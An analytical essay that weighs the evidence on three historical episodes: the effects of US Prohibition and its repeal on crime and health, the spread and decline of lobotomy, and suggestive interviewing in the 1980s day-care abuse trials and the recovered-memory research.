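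Every year the residents vote on how strictly to enforce. Let M be the amount people would drink under the ban without any enforcement, and s the share of that drinking that enforcement prevents. In simplified notation, crime in the city is then

crime = B + M(1 − s) + θMs + chance

B is the crime the city would have anyway. M(1 − s) is crime that comes from drinking, such as drunken fights. θMs is crime that comes from suppressing the trade, such as killings among bootleggers, and θ measures how violent the black market becomes. Rearranging gives

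crime = B + M + (θ − 1)Ms + chance

Stricter enforcement reduces crime if θ is below 1 and increases it if θ is above 1. Prohibitionists had promised less crime, so they were in effect assuming that θ was below 1.

Residents compare the year's homicide rate with what they expected. If it is higher, they raise their estimate of θ, though only partly, since one bad year may be chance. They then vote for less enforcement the following year and become less willing to support the ban.

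A city can therefore learn about θ only by enforcing the law. If s is zero, the term containing θ vanishes, and the homicide rate carries no information about θ. García-Jimeno's model predicts that if Americans had been less optimistic about the ban at the start, they would have enforced it less and suffered less violence, but public opinion would have turned against it more slowly.

In the draft he fitted the model to 66 cities with complete records for 1911–1936, using homicide rates, drunkenness arrests and police spending. He found that people across the range of moral views were at first extremely optimistic that a ban would work, though they disagreed strongly about whether drinking was wrong. The published article estimates that the alcohol market recovered to 60 percent of its former size as people learned otherwise and cities relaxed enforcement. That is close to Miron and Zwiebel's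 figure, but the agreement adds less support than it seems to because both estimates draw on crime statistics.

Referendum results fit this explanation fairly well. Before Prohibition, about three quarters of the counties in García-Jimeno's draft had dry majorities. In votes held late in Prohibition or after repeal, only 35 percent did. The shift was largest in places with many Catholics, Lutherans, Jews and immigrants, groups that generally disliked the ban, and homicide had also risen most in such cities. Many of the driest counties became even drier. The same pattern could have arisen if people in those cities simply missed drinking beer.

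The model rules out that explanation by assuming that moral views are fixed, so any change in support has to come from learning. Blocker, by contrast, describes how novels, films and newspapers made drinking look attractive to the young. In the model, people also learn only from local homicide, and each city has a fixed budget, so lost liquor taxes play no role.

The estimated 15 percent rise in homicide is also uncertain. In a simpler comparison in the draft, the homicide rate peaked about ten years after a city went dry, at 3.1 per 100,000 above its earlier level, with a standard error of 2.7. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 2 below the earlier level to 8 above it, which includes no rise. The 15 percent estimate therefore depends heavily on the model being right.

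If the violence came from enforcement, that may explain why homicide did not fall when cities went wet. Many cities had relaxed enforcement well before 1933, so repeal had less of it to end. The main analysis by Jacks and his colleagues also left out the 17 largest cities, including New York and Chicago, because nearly all of them went wet at once, leaving no dry cities for comparison.

### The campaign for repeal

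The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, headed by the industrialist Pierre du Pont, led the opposition in the 1920s. Its members were mainly conservative businessmen who disliked the new federal power. Pauline Sabin's Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform joined the campaign in 1929 and later recruited hundreds of thousands of members. Middle-class women had been the most eager supporters of Prohibition, so a mass organization of women against it was hard to dismiss. Both groups argued that the ban caused lawlessness.

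Some of Prohibition's rich supporters had come to agree. John D. Rockefeller Jr. wrote that he had "slowly and reluctantly" come to believe that drinking and crime had increased. García-Jimeno treats him as an example of someone who learned from the results. Levine and Reinarman think men like Rockefeller and du Pont also feared for themselves, because people who ignored the liquor laws might stop respecting property laws too.

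In 1931 the Wickersham Commission, President Hoover's commission on law enforcement, reported to Congress on the resentment the ban had caused. Workers saw employers who drank insisting that their employees be kept from temptation. The wealthy could generally get pure liquor, while poorer drinkers risked being poisoned. Matthew Woll, a labor leader, told the commission that Prohibition was making workers distrust the government. The commission's files contained the arrest counts that García-Jimeno used eighty years later.

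Blocker doubts that complaints about lawlessness were decisive in bringing about repeal. In 1928 voters chose Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who opposed it. The homicide rate had already peaked by then, so if the murders were turning voters against Prohibition, many were slow to act on it. Four years later, deep in the Depression, they elected Franklin Roosevelt, who favored repeal. Prohibitionists had long promised that banning alcohol would bring prosperity, and after 1929 their opponents could make the same promise about repeal.

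Before 1920, alcohol taxes supplied about 15 percent of all government revenue. Federal receipts from spirits fell from $365 million in 1919 to under $13 million in 1929. Repeal would bring in revenue for relief and put brewery workers back in jobs. Some of the repeal campaign's richest backers also hoped that liquor taxes would ease the pressure to raise taxes on income and inheritance.

But support had begun to erode before the crash. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, Montana in 1925, and Nevada and Wisconsin in 1928. Nine more states dropped theirs in 1931. García-Jimeno's published article also found no correlation between a city's finances and its wet vote, as Jacks and his colleagues note. This counts against a purely fiscal explanation, though a voter in a solvent city could still want federal relief or a job. Most likely, opinion in the cities turned against the ban during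 the 1920s, and the Depression then created a national majority for repeal.

Thirteen dry states could still have blocked an amendment. Congress therefore sent the question to specially elected state conventions instead of the legislatures, where the Anti-Saloon League had been effective at pressuring politicians. Candidates ran on wet or dry slates, so each election worked much like a referendum. In Texas, 61.4 percent voted for the wet slate. Conventions in 38 states ratified the amendment, and only South Carolina's rejected it. Beer with 3.2 percent alcohol was already on sale in most of the country by 7 April 1933.

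Repeal also allowed dry communities to stay dry. Arnold and Sieg estimated the value of this compromise from votes in the Texas legislature and 302 county referendums. According to their introduction, the best single statewide policy would have raised voters' welfare by 43 percent over the dry status quo, and letting each district choose would have raised it by up to 79 percent. But their abstract describes the 79 percent as a gain over the best single policy. Either way, much of the harm came from imposing one rule on people who disagreed.

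### Did Prohibition fail?

Blocker argues that Prohibition partly succeeded as a public health measure and failed politically because the economy collapsed. Drinking did not pass its earlier peak until the early 1970s. In 1939, six years after repeal, 42 percent of Americans told pollsters they did not drink. He thinks the ban helped produce a generation that drank moderately or not at all. In a note to a reprint nearly twenty years after the article first appeared, he says newer research has left him confident in his core argument.

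Levine and Reinarman instead take the same low consumption after 1933 as evidence that regulation could reduce drinking as much as a ban. Alcohol was then legal and sold under state licensing, yet Americans drank about as little as they had during Prohibition. Australia never banned alcohol nationally, but it tightened its regulations, and its death rate from cirrhosis fell from about 9 per 100,000 in 1912 to under 4 in 1933. Britain also cut drinking through strict regulation, and raised revenue from alcohol as well. If so, Prohibition brought very little added benefit for the harm it caused.

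This objection weakens the case for Prohibition as a policy, because other governments cut drinking and its harms with milder measures. It does not quite defeat Blocker's claim, however. Americans may have drunk little in the 1930s because of habits formed under the ban, but the Depression had also left many of them short of money, and a comparison with countries that never tried a ban cannot separate those effects.

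The two sides also judge Prohibition by different standards. Levine and Reinarman point out that the prohibitionists had set out to empty the prisons and abolish the slums, not to reduce cirrhosis. They plainly failed to achieve those goals. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, productivity and absenteeism did not measurably improve, and many drinkers switched to opium, cocaine and other drugs. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition*, a review of the evidence, warns against concluding that bans on alcohol always fail, arguing that partial prohibitions have since produced substantial health benefits with acceptable drawbacks.

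The most striking evidence for Blocker's side concerns infants. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) reconstructs which counties allowed alcohol each year from 1933 to 1939. It groups nearby counties in threes: one that went wet, one that stayed dry beside a wet neighbor, and one that stayed dry with only dry neighbors. Comparing nearby counties reduces the risk that regional differences explain the result.

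Relative to counties with only dry neighbors, infant deaths rose by 4.0 percent in counties that went wet, or about 2.4 extra deaths per 1,000 births, and by 4.7 percent in dry counties with a wet neighbor. Applied to the whole country, these estimates imply 26,960 additional infant deaths in six years. Jacks and colleagues reported the same percentages in the 2021 journal version of the study.

The researchers suspect that more women drank during pregnancy, but they have no data on mothers' drinking. Counties also did not choose their status at random. Legal liquor across the county line appears to have done as much harm as legal liquor at home, which is odd, although the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. If drinking in pregnancy was the cause, a warning might have saved some of these infants without any ban, but the Surgeon General did not issue one until 1981.

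Jacks and his colleagues conclude from their study of cities that repeal probably harmed public health in the short run. They carried out the study partly to test the common claim that repeal must have saved lives by ending gang violence and poisonings. They estimate that repeal led to 3,277 fewer accidental deaths a year and about 4,490 more infant deaths, a difference of about 1,200. But the accident figure covers only cities and the infant figure covers the whole country, so any poisonings that repeal prevented in the countryside would narrow the gap.

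## Lobotomy: patient follow-ups and controlled comparisons

Unlike national Prohibition, lobotomy left an obvious comparison group, because only some mental patients had the operation. Most early researchers did not use it.

In a lobotomy, surgeons cut connections between the frontal lobes and deeper regions of the brain, such as the thalamus. In the standard American version, the surgeon drilled a hole in each side of the skull, inserted a blunt, narrow knife and swung it to cut fibers he could not see. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz, who introduced the operation in 1935, called it leucotomy, and the British kept that name.

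The moral case for lobotomy rested on how badly patients lived without it. *Great and Desperate Cures* (1986), by the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein, gives the fullest account, and Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026) quotes it at length. In 1948 the American Psychiatric Association estimated that mental hospitals were more than 50 percent overcrowded, and its inspectors found 29 with no psychiatrist. The neurosurgeon James Watts described patients who lived naked in locked rooms and took their food through a crack in the door. After surgery, he said, even the worst could wear clothes, eat with other people and go outside. When colleagues suggested waiting for a gentler treatment, he replied that a man confined for five years "has already waited long enough".

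Drastic treatment was also normal in psychiatry. Doctors already put patients into comas with insulin and gave them convulsions with electric shocks. They also infected syphilis patients with malaria so that the fever would kill the bacteria. This treatment killed many patients, but it worked, and its inventor won the Nobel Prize in 1927.

### From twenty patients to ten thousand

In August 1935, Moniz attended a congress in London where two Yale researchers described chimpanzees whose frontal lobes they had largely destroyed. One chimpanzee had thrown tantrums when she made mistakes but was calm after surgery. Moniz did no animal experiments of his own. He and the surgeon Almeida Lima operated on twenty patients, first injecting alcohol into the brain and later cutting it, and they kept changing the technique.

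Moniz wrote up the results less than four months after the first operation. He reported that seven patients had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged. According to Valenstein, he never seriously considered that any of them might have become worse. Moniz did list serious side effects, which he expected to pass. But in a 1937 paper he called the operation "always safe" and, as *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points out, cited no adverse event.

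Watts and the neurologist Walter Freeman performed the first American lobotomy on 14 September 1936 and had done six by mid-November. In their first report, they warned that indiscriminate use "could result in vast harm" and reserved the operation for patients whom conservative treatment had failed. Adolf Meyer, a senior figure in American psychiatry, feared "an epidemic of hasty human experimentation", but he trusted Freeman and Watts to follow their patients carefully.

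The standard operation needed a neurosurgeon, whom few state hospitals could afford, and weeks or months of recovery. To get around these problems, Freeman began performing transorbital lobotomies in 1946. He made the patient unconscious with electric shocks, drove a pick-like instrument through the thin bone above each eye and swung it from side to side. This took about ten minutes, and he believed that psychiatrists with no surgical training could learn it. In August 1952 he did 225 of these operations in twelve days.

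Charles Limburg, an Air Force researcher, surveyed 855 American hospitals and medical schools in 1949. *A Brief Look at the Use of Psychosurgery* (2020) summarizes his results. He counted 9,991 patients up to 15 August 1949, estimated the true number at 10,706, and expected at least 12,000 by the end of the year. State mental hospitals accounted for about half of the patients and operated on twice as many women as men. Of the hospitals that replied, 58 percent expected more psychosurgery. Moniz shared the Nobel Prize that year.

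The usual American total, which the Astral Codex Ten review repeats, is about 50,000 operations in the 1940s and early 1950s. That is hard to reconcile with Limburg's survey, whose projection implies a pace of about 3,500 operations a year in late 1949. Reaching 50,000 by the end of 1954 would have taken about 7,600 a year. Limburg's count is too low by an unknown amount, because it leaves out operations in doctors' offices and in many general hospitals.

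### Why the early results looked good

Starting in May 1946, doctors at Fairfield State Hospital operated on 107 patients they had nearly given up on, who had been ill for an average of 7.4 years. *Frontal Lobotomy* reports that 56.7 percent improved significantly and 37.4 percent were able to leave the hospital. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how many similar patients would have left without the operation.

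Many patients did leave without surgery. *Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications* cites an earlier study of people admitted for the first time with schizophrenia between 1943 and 1952. Within ten years, 72.5 percent had gone home. That is too high a benchmark for the Fairfield patients, who had already spent an average of 4.4 years in hospital, but it shows that schizophrenia did not usually mean a lifetime in an institution. Doctors are also likely to propose surgery when a patient's symptoms are at their worst. If symptoms come and go, some of those patients will look better a year later with or without surgery.

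The people who judged the results had often recommended or performed the operation. *Evaluation of Immediate and Late Results of Prefrontal Lobotomy in 600 Cases* describes a series in which one surgeon operated on every patient and the same psychiatrists followed them throughout. The psychiatrists considered about 1 percent of the patients worse off and wrote that personality changes "have not been a practical problem".

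Patients and hospital staff faced different practical problems, and quiet patients made life easier for the staff. When doctors in Devon, England, first tried the operation in 1943, they hoped it would benefit staff as well as patients, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*. Freeman and Watts even treated confusion as a sign of success. They often kept patients awake during surgery and asked them to sing or to subtract sevens from a hundred. If a patient showed no drowsiness or disorientation, they often cut more.

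Short follow-ups missed some of the failures. In 1941 a prisoner known as J.S., who had committed sex offenses against boys, had a lobotomy. A journal article described him as a success, and he left prison the following year. A few years later he was confused and often incontinent, could not keep a job, and was secretly propositioning boys again.

Psychological tests could also fail to detect the damage. Carolyn W., who underwent two lobotomies, had an IQ between 115 and 120, and strangers usually noticed nothing wrong. Yet she needed full-time care and took whichever bus came first, even when she could say which one she needed. Valenstein acknowledges that fourteen years in an institution and repeated electric shocks may have caused some of her difficulties.

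Freeman followed his patients for many years. In *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, which covers 3,000 of them, he reported that about 70 percent of patients with schizophrenia, 80 percent of those with mood disorders and 90 percent of those with neuroses were living outside the hospital five to ten years after prefrontal lobotomy. But private patients did twice as well as state hospital patients, and much of that difference probably came from how ill they were and whether their families could take them in. Living outside the hospital was also a low standard. According to Allen (2019), in *An obsession, a hobby or an expiation?*, only about a third of Freeman's patients could work outside the home.

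### Comparisons with unoperated patients

Controlled studies of lobotomy had mixed results. *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients*, published in 1951, compared lobotomized patients with controls whom doctors had also selected for lobotomy but had not operated on. About 37 percent of the lobotomized patients went home, versus about 2 percent of the controls.

A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than the operation may have caused it. If some controls missed surgery because their relatives refused consent or had lost touch, those relatives may also have been less likely to take them home. Discharge also depends on doctors, and those who expected lobotomy to work may have been more willing to send lobotomized patients home.

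The Veterans Administration, which ran the hospitals for former soldiers, lobotomized 1,930 patients between April 1947 and September 1950, according to Advisory Board's *Thousands of military veterans were lobotomized after WWII* (2013), a summary of a newspaper investigation. Three of the agency's staff, Jenkins, Holsopple and Lorr (1954), compared lobotomized schizophrenic patients with others whose symptoms had been equally severe. In *Effects of Prefrontal Lobotomy on Patients with Severe Chronic Schizophrenia*, they reported that both groups tended to improve, which confirmed the need for controls. But the lobotomized patients improved more often, and were less anxious, withdrawn and disorganized. These improvements in symptoms do not show how much initiative or feeling the patients had lost.

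The strongest evidence against lobotomy came from the neurosurgeon Kenneth McKenzie, one of its Canadian pioneers. In 1946 he had reported encouraging results from his first 27 patients, all of whom survived. He counted only four as total failures, though TVO, Ontario's public broadcaster, notes that one of the supposed successes could not hold a job for more than a few months and wandered away from home.

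In *Prefrontal Leukotomy*, McKenzie and Kaczanowski (1964) compared 183 lobotomized patients with a closely similar group who had not had the operation. After five years, they found no significant difference in how many had left the hospital. They also found no type of patient who consistently did better with surgery when they grouped patients by diagnosis, education, family attitude or course of illness. Todkill (1999), writing in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, calls the result unexpected.

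A result of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small benefit. If the two groups were about the same size and roughly half of each had gone home, the margin of error was about 10 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a gain of a few points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the 35-point gap in the 1951 study. Either the 1951 controls were a poor match or the advantage faded with time. Relapse could explain some fading. *Prefrontal Lobotomy and Transorbital Leucotomy*, a study of 175 patients, found that relapses and failures were common and that doctors had no valid way to predict who would benefit.

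McKenzie and Kaczanowski did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may still have differed. They mainly measured discharge, while Jenkins and his colleagues looked at symptoms. Both findings can be true if lobotomy calmed patients without making them more able to live outside a hospital. In that case, the claim that it returned people to society was wrong, but the claim that it relieved distress was partly right.

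### Did chlorpromazine end it?

Chlorpromazine, introduced in 1952, was the first drug with a definite effect on schizophrenia. American doctors could prescribe it widely from 1954. In the usual account, which *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* repeats, criticism of lobotomy had been growing, but the new drugs were the main reason for its decline. Valenstein agrees. This is plausible, since more than 90 percent of the hospitals that answered Limburg's survey question about which conditions they operated for listed schizophrenia.

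The best yearly counts come from England and Wales. Hansard (1958), the official record of the British Parliament, gives the numbers for the 1950s, and Hansard (1975) gives the later ones.

| Year | Operations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 1,442 | National Health Service hospitals |
| 1950 | 1,337 | same |
| 1951 | 1,308 | same |
| 1952 | 1,355 | same |
| 1957 | 728 | regional hospitals with 100 or more beds |
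| 1966 | 380 | estimate, slightly different list of operations |
| 1972 | 170 | estimate, slightly different list of operations |

The number of operations hardly changed from 1949 to 1952, then fell by up to 46 percent by 1957. The 1957 count left out some hospitals, so the real fall may have been smaller. The timing fits the arrival of chlorpromazine, but the minister had no figures for 1953 to 1956, so the table can't show whether the decline began before or after the drug was in common use. For the United States, Limburg's survey stops in 1949, and Valenstein puts the peak years between 1949 and 1952.

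In Sweden, the standard operation was in decline before the drug existed. Surgeons there had adopted it quickly from 1944, and at first more than 15 percent of patients in some hospitals died after surgery. According to *Psychosurgery in Sweden 1944*, hospitals were already phasing out prefrontal lobotomy before 1950 in favor of more refined brain operations. In *Lobotomins okända historia*, Ögren and Sjöström found at least 4,500 lobotomies between 1944 and 1964 in the hospitals' annual reports, three times an earlier estimate.

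The Soviet Union banned lobotomy on 9 December 1950, also before chlorpromazine came into use. The health ministry said in its decree that the operation contradicted the basic principles of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. Lichterman notes in *Why was psychosurgery prohibited in the USSR?* that Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, had already printed a letter attacking the treatment as pseudoscience.

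The Soviet debate had begun as a medical one. According to *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017), supporters defended the operation as a last resort that made patients easier to manage and let some return to work. Opponents saw mental illness as a process involving the whole body, and thought the brain injury mattered more than the change in behavior. Psychiatrists competing for control of their institutions then used party slogans against their rivals, and the party made the dispute part of its campaign against Western influence. The ban therefore shows that a government could end lobotomy without a substitute, but it is much weaker evidence that Soviet doctors had settled the medical question.

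Western doctors had criticized the operation from the start. Meyer voiced his fears in 1936. Most neurosurgeons, including Watts, objected to the transorbital version, and Watts stopped working with Freeman over it. When the Yale researcher John Fulton heard that Freeman was operating in his office with an ice pick, he asked Freeman why he did not use a shotgun. Goldstein (1950), in *Prefrontal Lobotomy*, warned readers of Scientific American about the operation's effects on mental capacity. Time's *Medicine*, reporting on a later Soviet attack on lobotomy, noted that many Western specialists did not approve of the operation either. But its use kept growing for well over a decade after Meyer's warning, so criticism alone was evidently not enough to stop it.

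Chlorpromazine probably caused much of the decline in lobotomies in Britain and the United States, but it did not start the decline everywhere, and it did not end the operation. According to *Egas Moniz*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, from about 1960 surgeons used smaller cuts and operated only in special cases, such as severe anxiety or compulsions that had resisted other treatment. Freeman kept using the transorbital method until February 1967, when a woman died after her third lobotomy and the hospital withdrew his right to operate.

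McKenzie and Kaczanowski published their study in 1964, after most of the decline had happened, so it cannot have caused the decline.

### Valenstein and Pressman

Valenstein blames weak evidence, ambition, uncritical doctors and reporters, rivalry between specialties and the cost of running state hospitals. He portrays Moniz as in a hurry for recognition, publishing a monograph and seven articles on essentially the same patients in 1936. But Valenstein does not blame a few rogues, because many of those involved were respected physicians and the demand was so great that someone else would probably have developed a similar operation.

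The historian Jack Pressman argued that the doctors were reasonable by the standards of their time, and a good deal of evidence supports him. Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, wrote that the usual British criteria were that the illness had not responded to other treatment and had a negligible chance of improving by itself. Some American hospitals told Limburg that they operated only after at least two years of illness. A careful psychiatrist who read the controlled studies of 1951 and 1954 would also have found support for the operation. It would be unfair to expect that psychiatrist to know what McKenzie and Kaczanowski would find ten years later.

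But the standards of the time also included the warnings. Meyer had asked for careful follow-up in 1936, and the doctors who ran the 1951 study understood why they needed controls. Supporters had justified the risk by saying that the patients had no other hope, yet some patients were far from hopeless. For example, Veterans Administration doctors occasionally lobotomized men they had identified as homosexual.

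Pressman's defense is therefore convincing for a doctor who operated in 1945 on someone who had spent years in a locked ward, but much less so for Freeman, who came to believe in operating early in an illness. In July 1950 he met Allen's mother, Gretchen, on a Friday, diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and operated the following Monday. She was 33, living at home and looking after two children, and had already had some electroshock treatment. Freeman had not asked her family why they had come to him instead of a psychiatrist. He had good reason to wait, because he and Watts had set a rule in 1936 that conservative treatment should come first.

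## Ritual abuse prosecutions and recovered memories: interview experiments and court records

In the American day-care trials of the 1980s, physical evidence was scarce, and prosecutors relied mostly on what very young children had told investigators. Many therapists, social workers and prosecutors had come to believe that children do not invent sexual abuse, and that adults must therefore believe children who report it. Some therapists also believed that adults could repress memories of childhood abuse and recover them with help.

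Both beliefs were a response to real neglect. Doctors paid little attention to child abuse until 1962, when the pediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues described "the battered-child syndrome". By the end of that decade every state required doctors to report suspected cases. Sexual abuse took longer to gain attention, and psychiatric textbooks of the 1970s still described incest as extremely rare. In 1983 the psychiatrist Roland Summit explained that victims often seemed unconvincing because they kept the abuse secret, disclosed it late and often took the accusation back.

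Later research supports much of this. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, cite an estimate that half of children with substantiated abuse deny it when first questioned. The mistake was to treat a denial as a sign of abuse. Suppose a child is equally likely to have been abused or not, and that half of abused children and all other children deny it at first. A denial then lowers the chance of abuse from one in two to one in three. An interviewer who keeps asking until the child says yes ignores this weak evidence against abuse.

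### McMartin

In August 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told police that Ray Buckey, a teacher at the McMartin Preschool, had abused her young son. The police wrote to other parents at the school, naming Buckey and asking them to question their children. Therapists at a Los Angeles clinic then interviewed hundreds of children, and the accusations grew to include other teachers, secret tunnels and strange ceremonies.

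A grand jury indicted seven people in 1984. Two years later the district attorney dropped the charges against five of them, leaving Buckey and his mother, Peggy McMartin Buckey. In January 1990 a jury acquitted her on all counts and him on most. A second jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case that summer. It had lasted seven years without a conviction, and Buckey had spent about five of those years in jail.

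The jurors had watched videotapes of the clinic's interviews. Several said afterwards that they thought some of the children had suffered abuse, but that the questioning made it impossible to tell who had done it.

### The Michaels case

Kelly Michaels, a college senior, worked at the Wee Care nursery in Maplewood, New Jersey, for seven months, and nobody complained about her. Just after she resigned in April 1985, a four-year-old boy having his temperature taken at the doctor's said that his teacher did the same thing to him at nap time. His mother reported the remark, and the county prosecutor opened an investigation.

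The first indictment, on 6 June, had three counts and involved three boys. By November there were more than 200 counts. The trial lasted nine months, and in April 1988 the jury convicted Michaels on 115 counts. The judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison.

The fullest account of the questioning is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994). The court had transcripts for 34 children, about half of those the state's child welfare agency had interviewed. Interviewers asked 29 of the children questions that stated or strongly suggested that sexual acts had taken place. They told 17 that other children had already said Michaels did bad things, and 15 that she was in jail because of it. They showed children the handcuffs from her arrest and gave mock police badges to those who cooperated. None of the children described sexual abuse when interviewers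 simply asked what they remembered.

The investigator who conducted most of the interviews described them as "in essence the beginning of the healing process". He assumed that something had happened to the children and saw it as his duty to relieve their anxiety about it. The court called the investigation professionally inept, but it blamed poor training and excessive zeal and did not find conscious bad faith.

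An appeal court reversed Michaels's conviction in 1993. *Child Witness and Presumption Authenticity After State v. Michaels*, a critical article on the case, lists three grounds: the state's expert went beyond what an expert may say, the children should not have testified by closed-circuit television, and suggestive interviews might have tainted their accounts. Michaels had been in custody since April 1988, according to the appeal decision, *State v. Michaels*.

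The state wanted to try her again, but the New Jersey Supreme Court held in June 1994 that a judge must first examine the children's evidence in two steps. The defendant first has to produce "some evidence" that suggestive or coercive interviews led to the children's statements. The state must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statements are reliable despite the interviews. Experts may explain how a style of questioning can distort memory, but they may not say whether a particular child is credible. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury weighs it without regard to the judge's ruling.

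The court based this approach on how it treats eyewitnesses who pick a suspect from an unfair line-up and witnesses who remember a crime only under hypnosis. Such witnesses may sincerely believe a mistaken memory, so cross-examination is unlikely to expose the mistake. Prosecutors dropped the case against Michaels that December.

According to the critical article, the rule creates a new barrier to children's evidence. The court had tried to avoid this by placing the initial burden on the defendant, since it presumed child witnesses to be no less reliable than others. Later practice suggests that a careful interviewer can meet the standard. In one appeal posted on the New Jersey Courts website, the trial judge had heard a challenge under the Michaels rule, found that the detective had used none of the condemned methods, and admitted the child's recorded interview. Other state courts were divided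 on whether to adopt the rule, but more of them began to allow such hearings.

In 1987, a national center for child abuse prosecutors warned against these methods, telling interviewers to stay neutral, avoid leading questions and not repeat what other children had said. The warning came too late for the interviews in the Michaels case but in time for the trial, which opened in June of that year.

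### Experiments on children's testimony

Early research was of limited use to courts because psychologists had mostly tested how a single misleading question affected children's memory of a dull event. The *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994) explained that researchers had only begun to copy the conditions that bring children to court in the previous five years.

Garven and colleagues tested interview techniques taken from the McMartin transcripts (*More than suggestion*, 1998). A visitor came to a classroom, and the researchers later questioned preschool children about things he had not done. The 30 children who were asked only suggestive questions agreed with 17 percent of the false accusations. The researchers questioned another 36 with the McMartin techniques, which added social pressure and rewards, such as telling a child what others had said or praising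 the desired answer. These children agreed with 58 percent of the false accusations.

The accusations were much milder than those in the McMartin case, so the 58 percent is not an estimate of how many McMartin children gave false answers. The comparison between the two groups is more useful because the McMartin interviewers had done much more than ask leading questions. Arguing that a few leading questions do little harm would not be enough to defend their interviews.

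Leichtman and Ceci's *The effects of stereotypes and suggestions on preschoolers' reports* tested how two influences, separately and together, affected children's accounts of a stranger's visit. Some children heard before the visit that he was clumsy, some heard suggestions afterwards that he had done damage, some heard both, and a control group heard neither. Ten weeks after the visit, the researchers asked the children open questions about it. The control group was accurate. The stereotype alone produced a modest number of false reports, the suggestions alone produced many, and children who had heard both made false reports at high rates. Older children resisted much better than younger ones. Preschoolers can therefore be good witnesses if nobody has coached them, which is why the first interview is so important.

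For *The nature of children's true and false narratives*, Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke repeatedly interviewed preschoolers about real and invented events. The invented stories contained more spontaneous detail and more aggression than the true ones, so a juror who took vivid detail as a sign of truth would have been wrong more often than right. The false stories also changed more from one telling to the next, which was a better clue, but a court can use it only with a record of every telling. In the Michaels case, the child welfare investigator did not begin taping until 19 June 1985, nearly two weeks after the first indictment.

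These experiments do not discredit children's testimony in general. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) compares 54 interviews from those two cases and from an ordinary child protection service. Suggestive techniques were much more common in the two daycare cases than in the service's interviews.

### Recovered memories

In recovered-memory cases, the witness was usually an adult who had entered therapy with no memory of abuse. The therapists believed the mind represses traumatic memories, which keep doing harm until the patient recovers them. According to *False memories in forensic psychology*, the therapists' methods included hypnosis, guided imagery and group therapy, repeated over weeks or years. From 1989, some states extended the time limits for lawsuits so people could sue over abuse they had only recently remembered.

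In 1995 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could create a memory of an entire event. They gave 24 adults four short stories from their childhood, supposedly supplied by a relative. Three were true, but the researchers had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and an elderly woman helped. After a written survey and two interviews, six of the 24 reported remembering at least part of the false story. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that implanting a memory was possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

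Critics objected to the small sample and to the vague definition of a memory. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues published a plan in advance, then repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people (*Lost in the Mall Again*, 2023). They excluded another 63 because a relative thought they might really have got lost in a shopping center as children. Coders judged that 15 percent had a false memory at the survey stage, 19 percent at the first interview and 35 percent at the second.

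The share of participants who had a false memory depends heavily on what counts as one. While 14 percent said they remembered the event, another 52 percent believed it had happened. In 2024 the psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reexamined the transcripts for six core details of the invented story, such as crying and being found by an elderly woman. They also noted when a participant seemed to be describing a different, real event. By their strictest criteria, only 4 percent had a false memory.

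| Standard applied to the same 123 people | Share |
|---|---|
| Participant remembered the event or believed it happened | 66% |
| Coders found a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Participant claimed to remember it | 14% |
| Coders found a full memory | 8% |
| Andrews and Brewin's strictest criteria | 4% |

Andrews and Brewin found that about half of the participants coded as having false memories had described a similar experience that might have been real. Royal Holloway's announcement, *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, makes the stronger claim that these people had actually been lost before. Nobody can establish that from a transcript, since a participant could have invented the earlier experience too.

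*Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply by Loftus and others, argues that people build all memories partly from other experiences, so a false memory will naturally contain traces of real events. In their reply, Murphy and her colleague Ciara Greene pointed out that one of the six core details was the child's age, which none of the people with full memories had mentioned. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) review both sides in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* and seem right to note that the critics dispute the rate more effectively than the possibility of implanting a memory. Neither coding scheme was very reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between coders fell as low as 0.60 for Murphy's team and 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin.

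The false memories were weaker than real ones. When the researchers revealed that one story was fake, 85 percent of participants correctly identified it. Outsiders had more trouble. Murphy and her colleagues showed interview extracts to 1,006 mock jurors, who judged that the speaker was remembering the invented event 39 percent of the time. Szojka and colleagues object that real jurors would also hear cross-examination and a judge's instructions.

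### From a shopping mall to abuse

Getting lost is a common and fairly mild experience, and implanting a memory of it does not show that anyone's memory of abuse is false. Szojka and colleagues argue that the mall studies make false accusations seem more common than they are. Most children know stories about getting lost, but few know enough about sexual abuse to imagine it. They cite a 1999 experiment by Pezdek and Hodge, who suggested two false events to children: getting lost in a mall and undergoing an unfamiliar medical procedure. Most children remembered neither event, and the rest were far more likely to remember getting lost than the procedure. Shame, fear and affection for the abuser also discourage children from making accusations. Of 500 reported cases in one American study, only 17 percent reached court.

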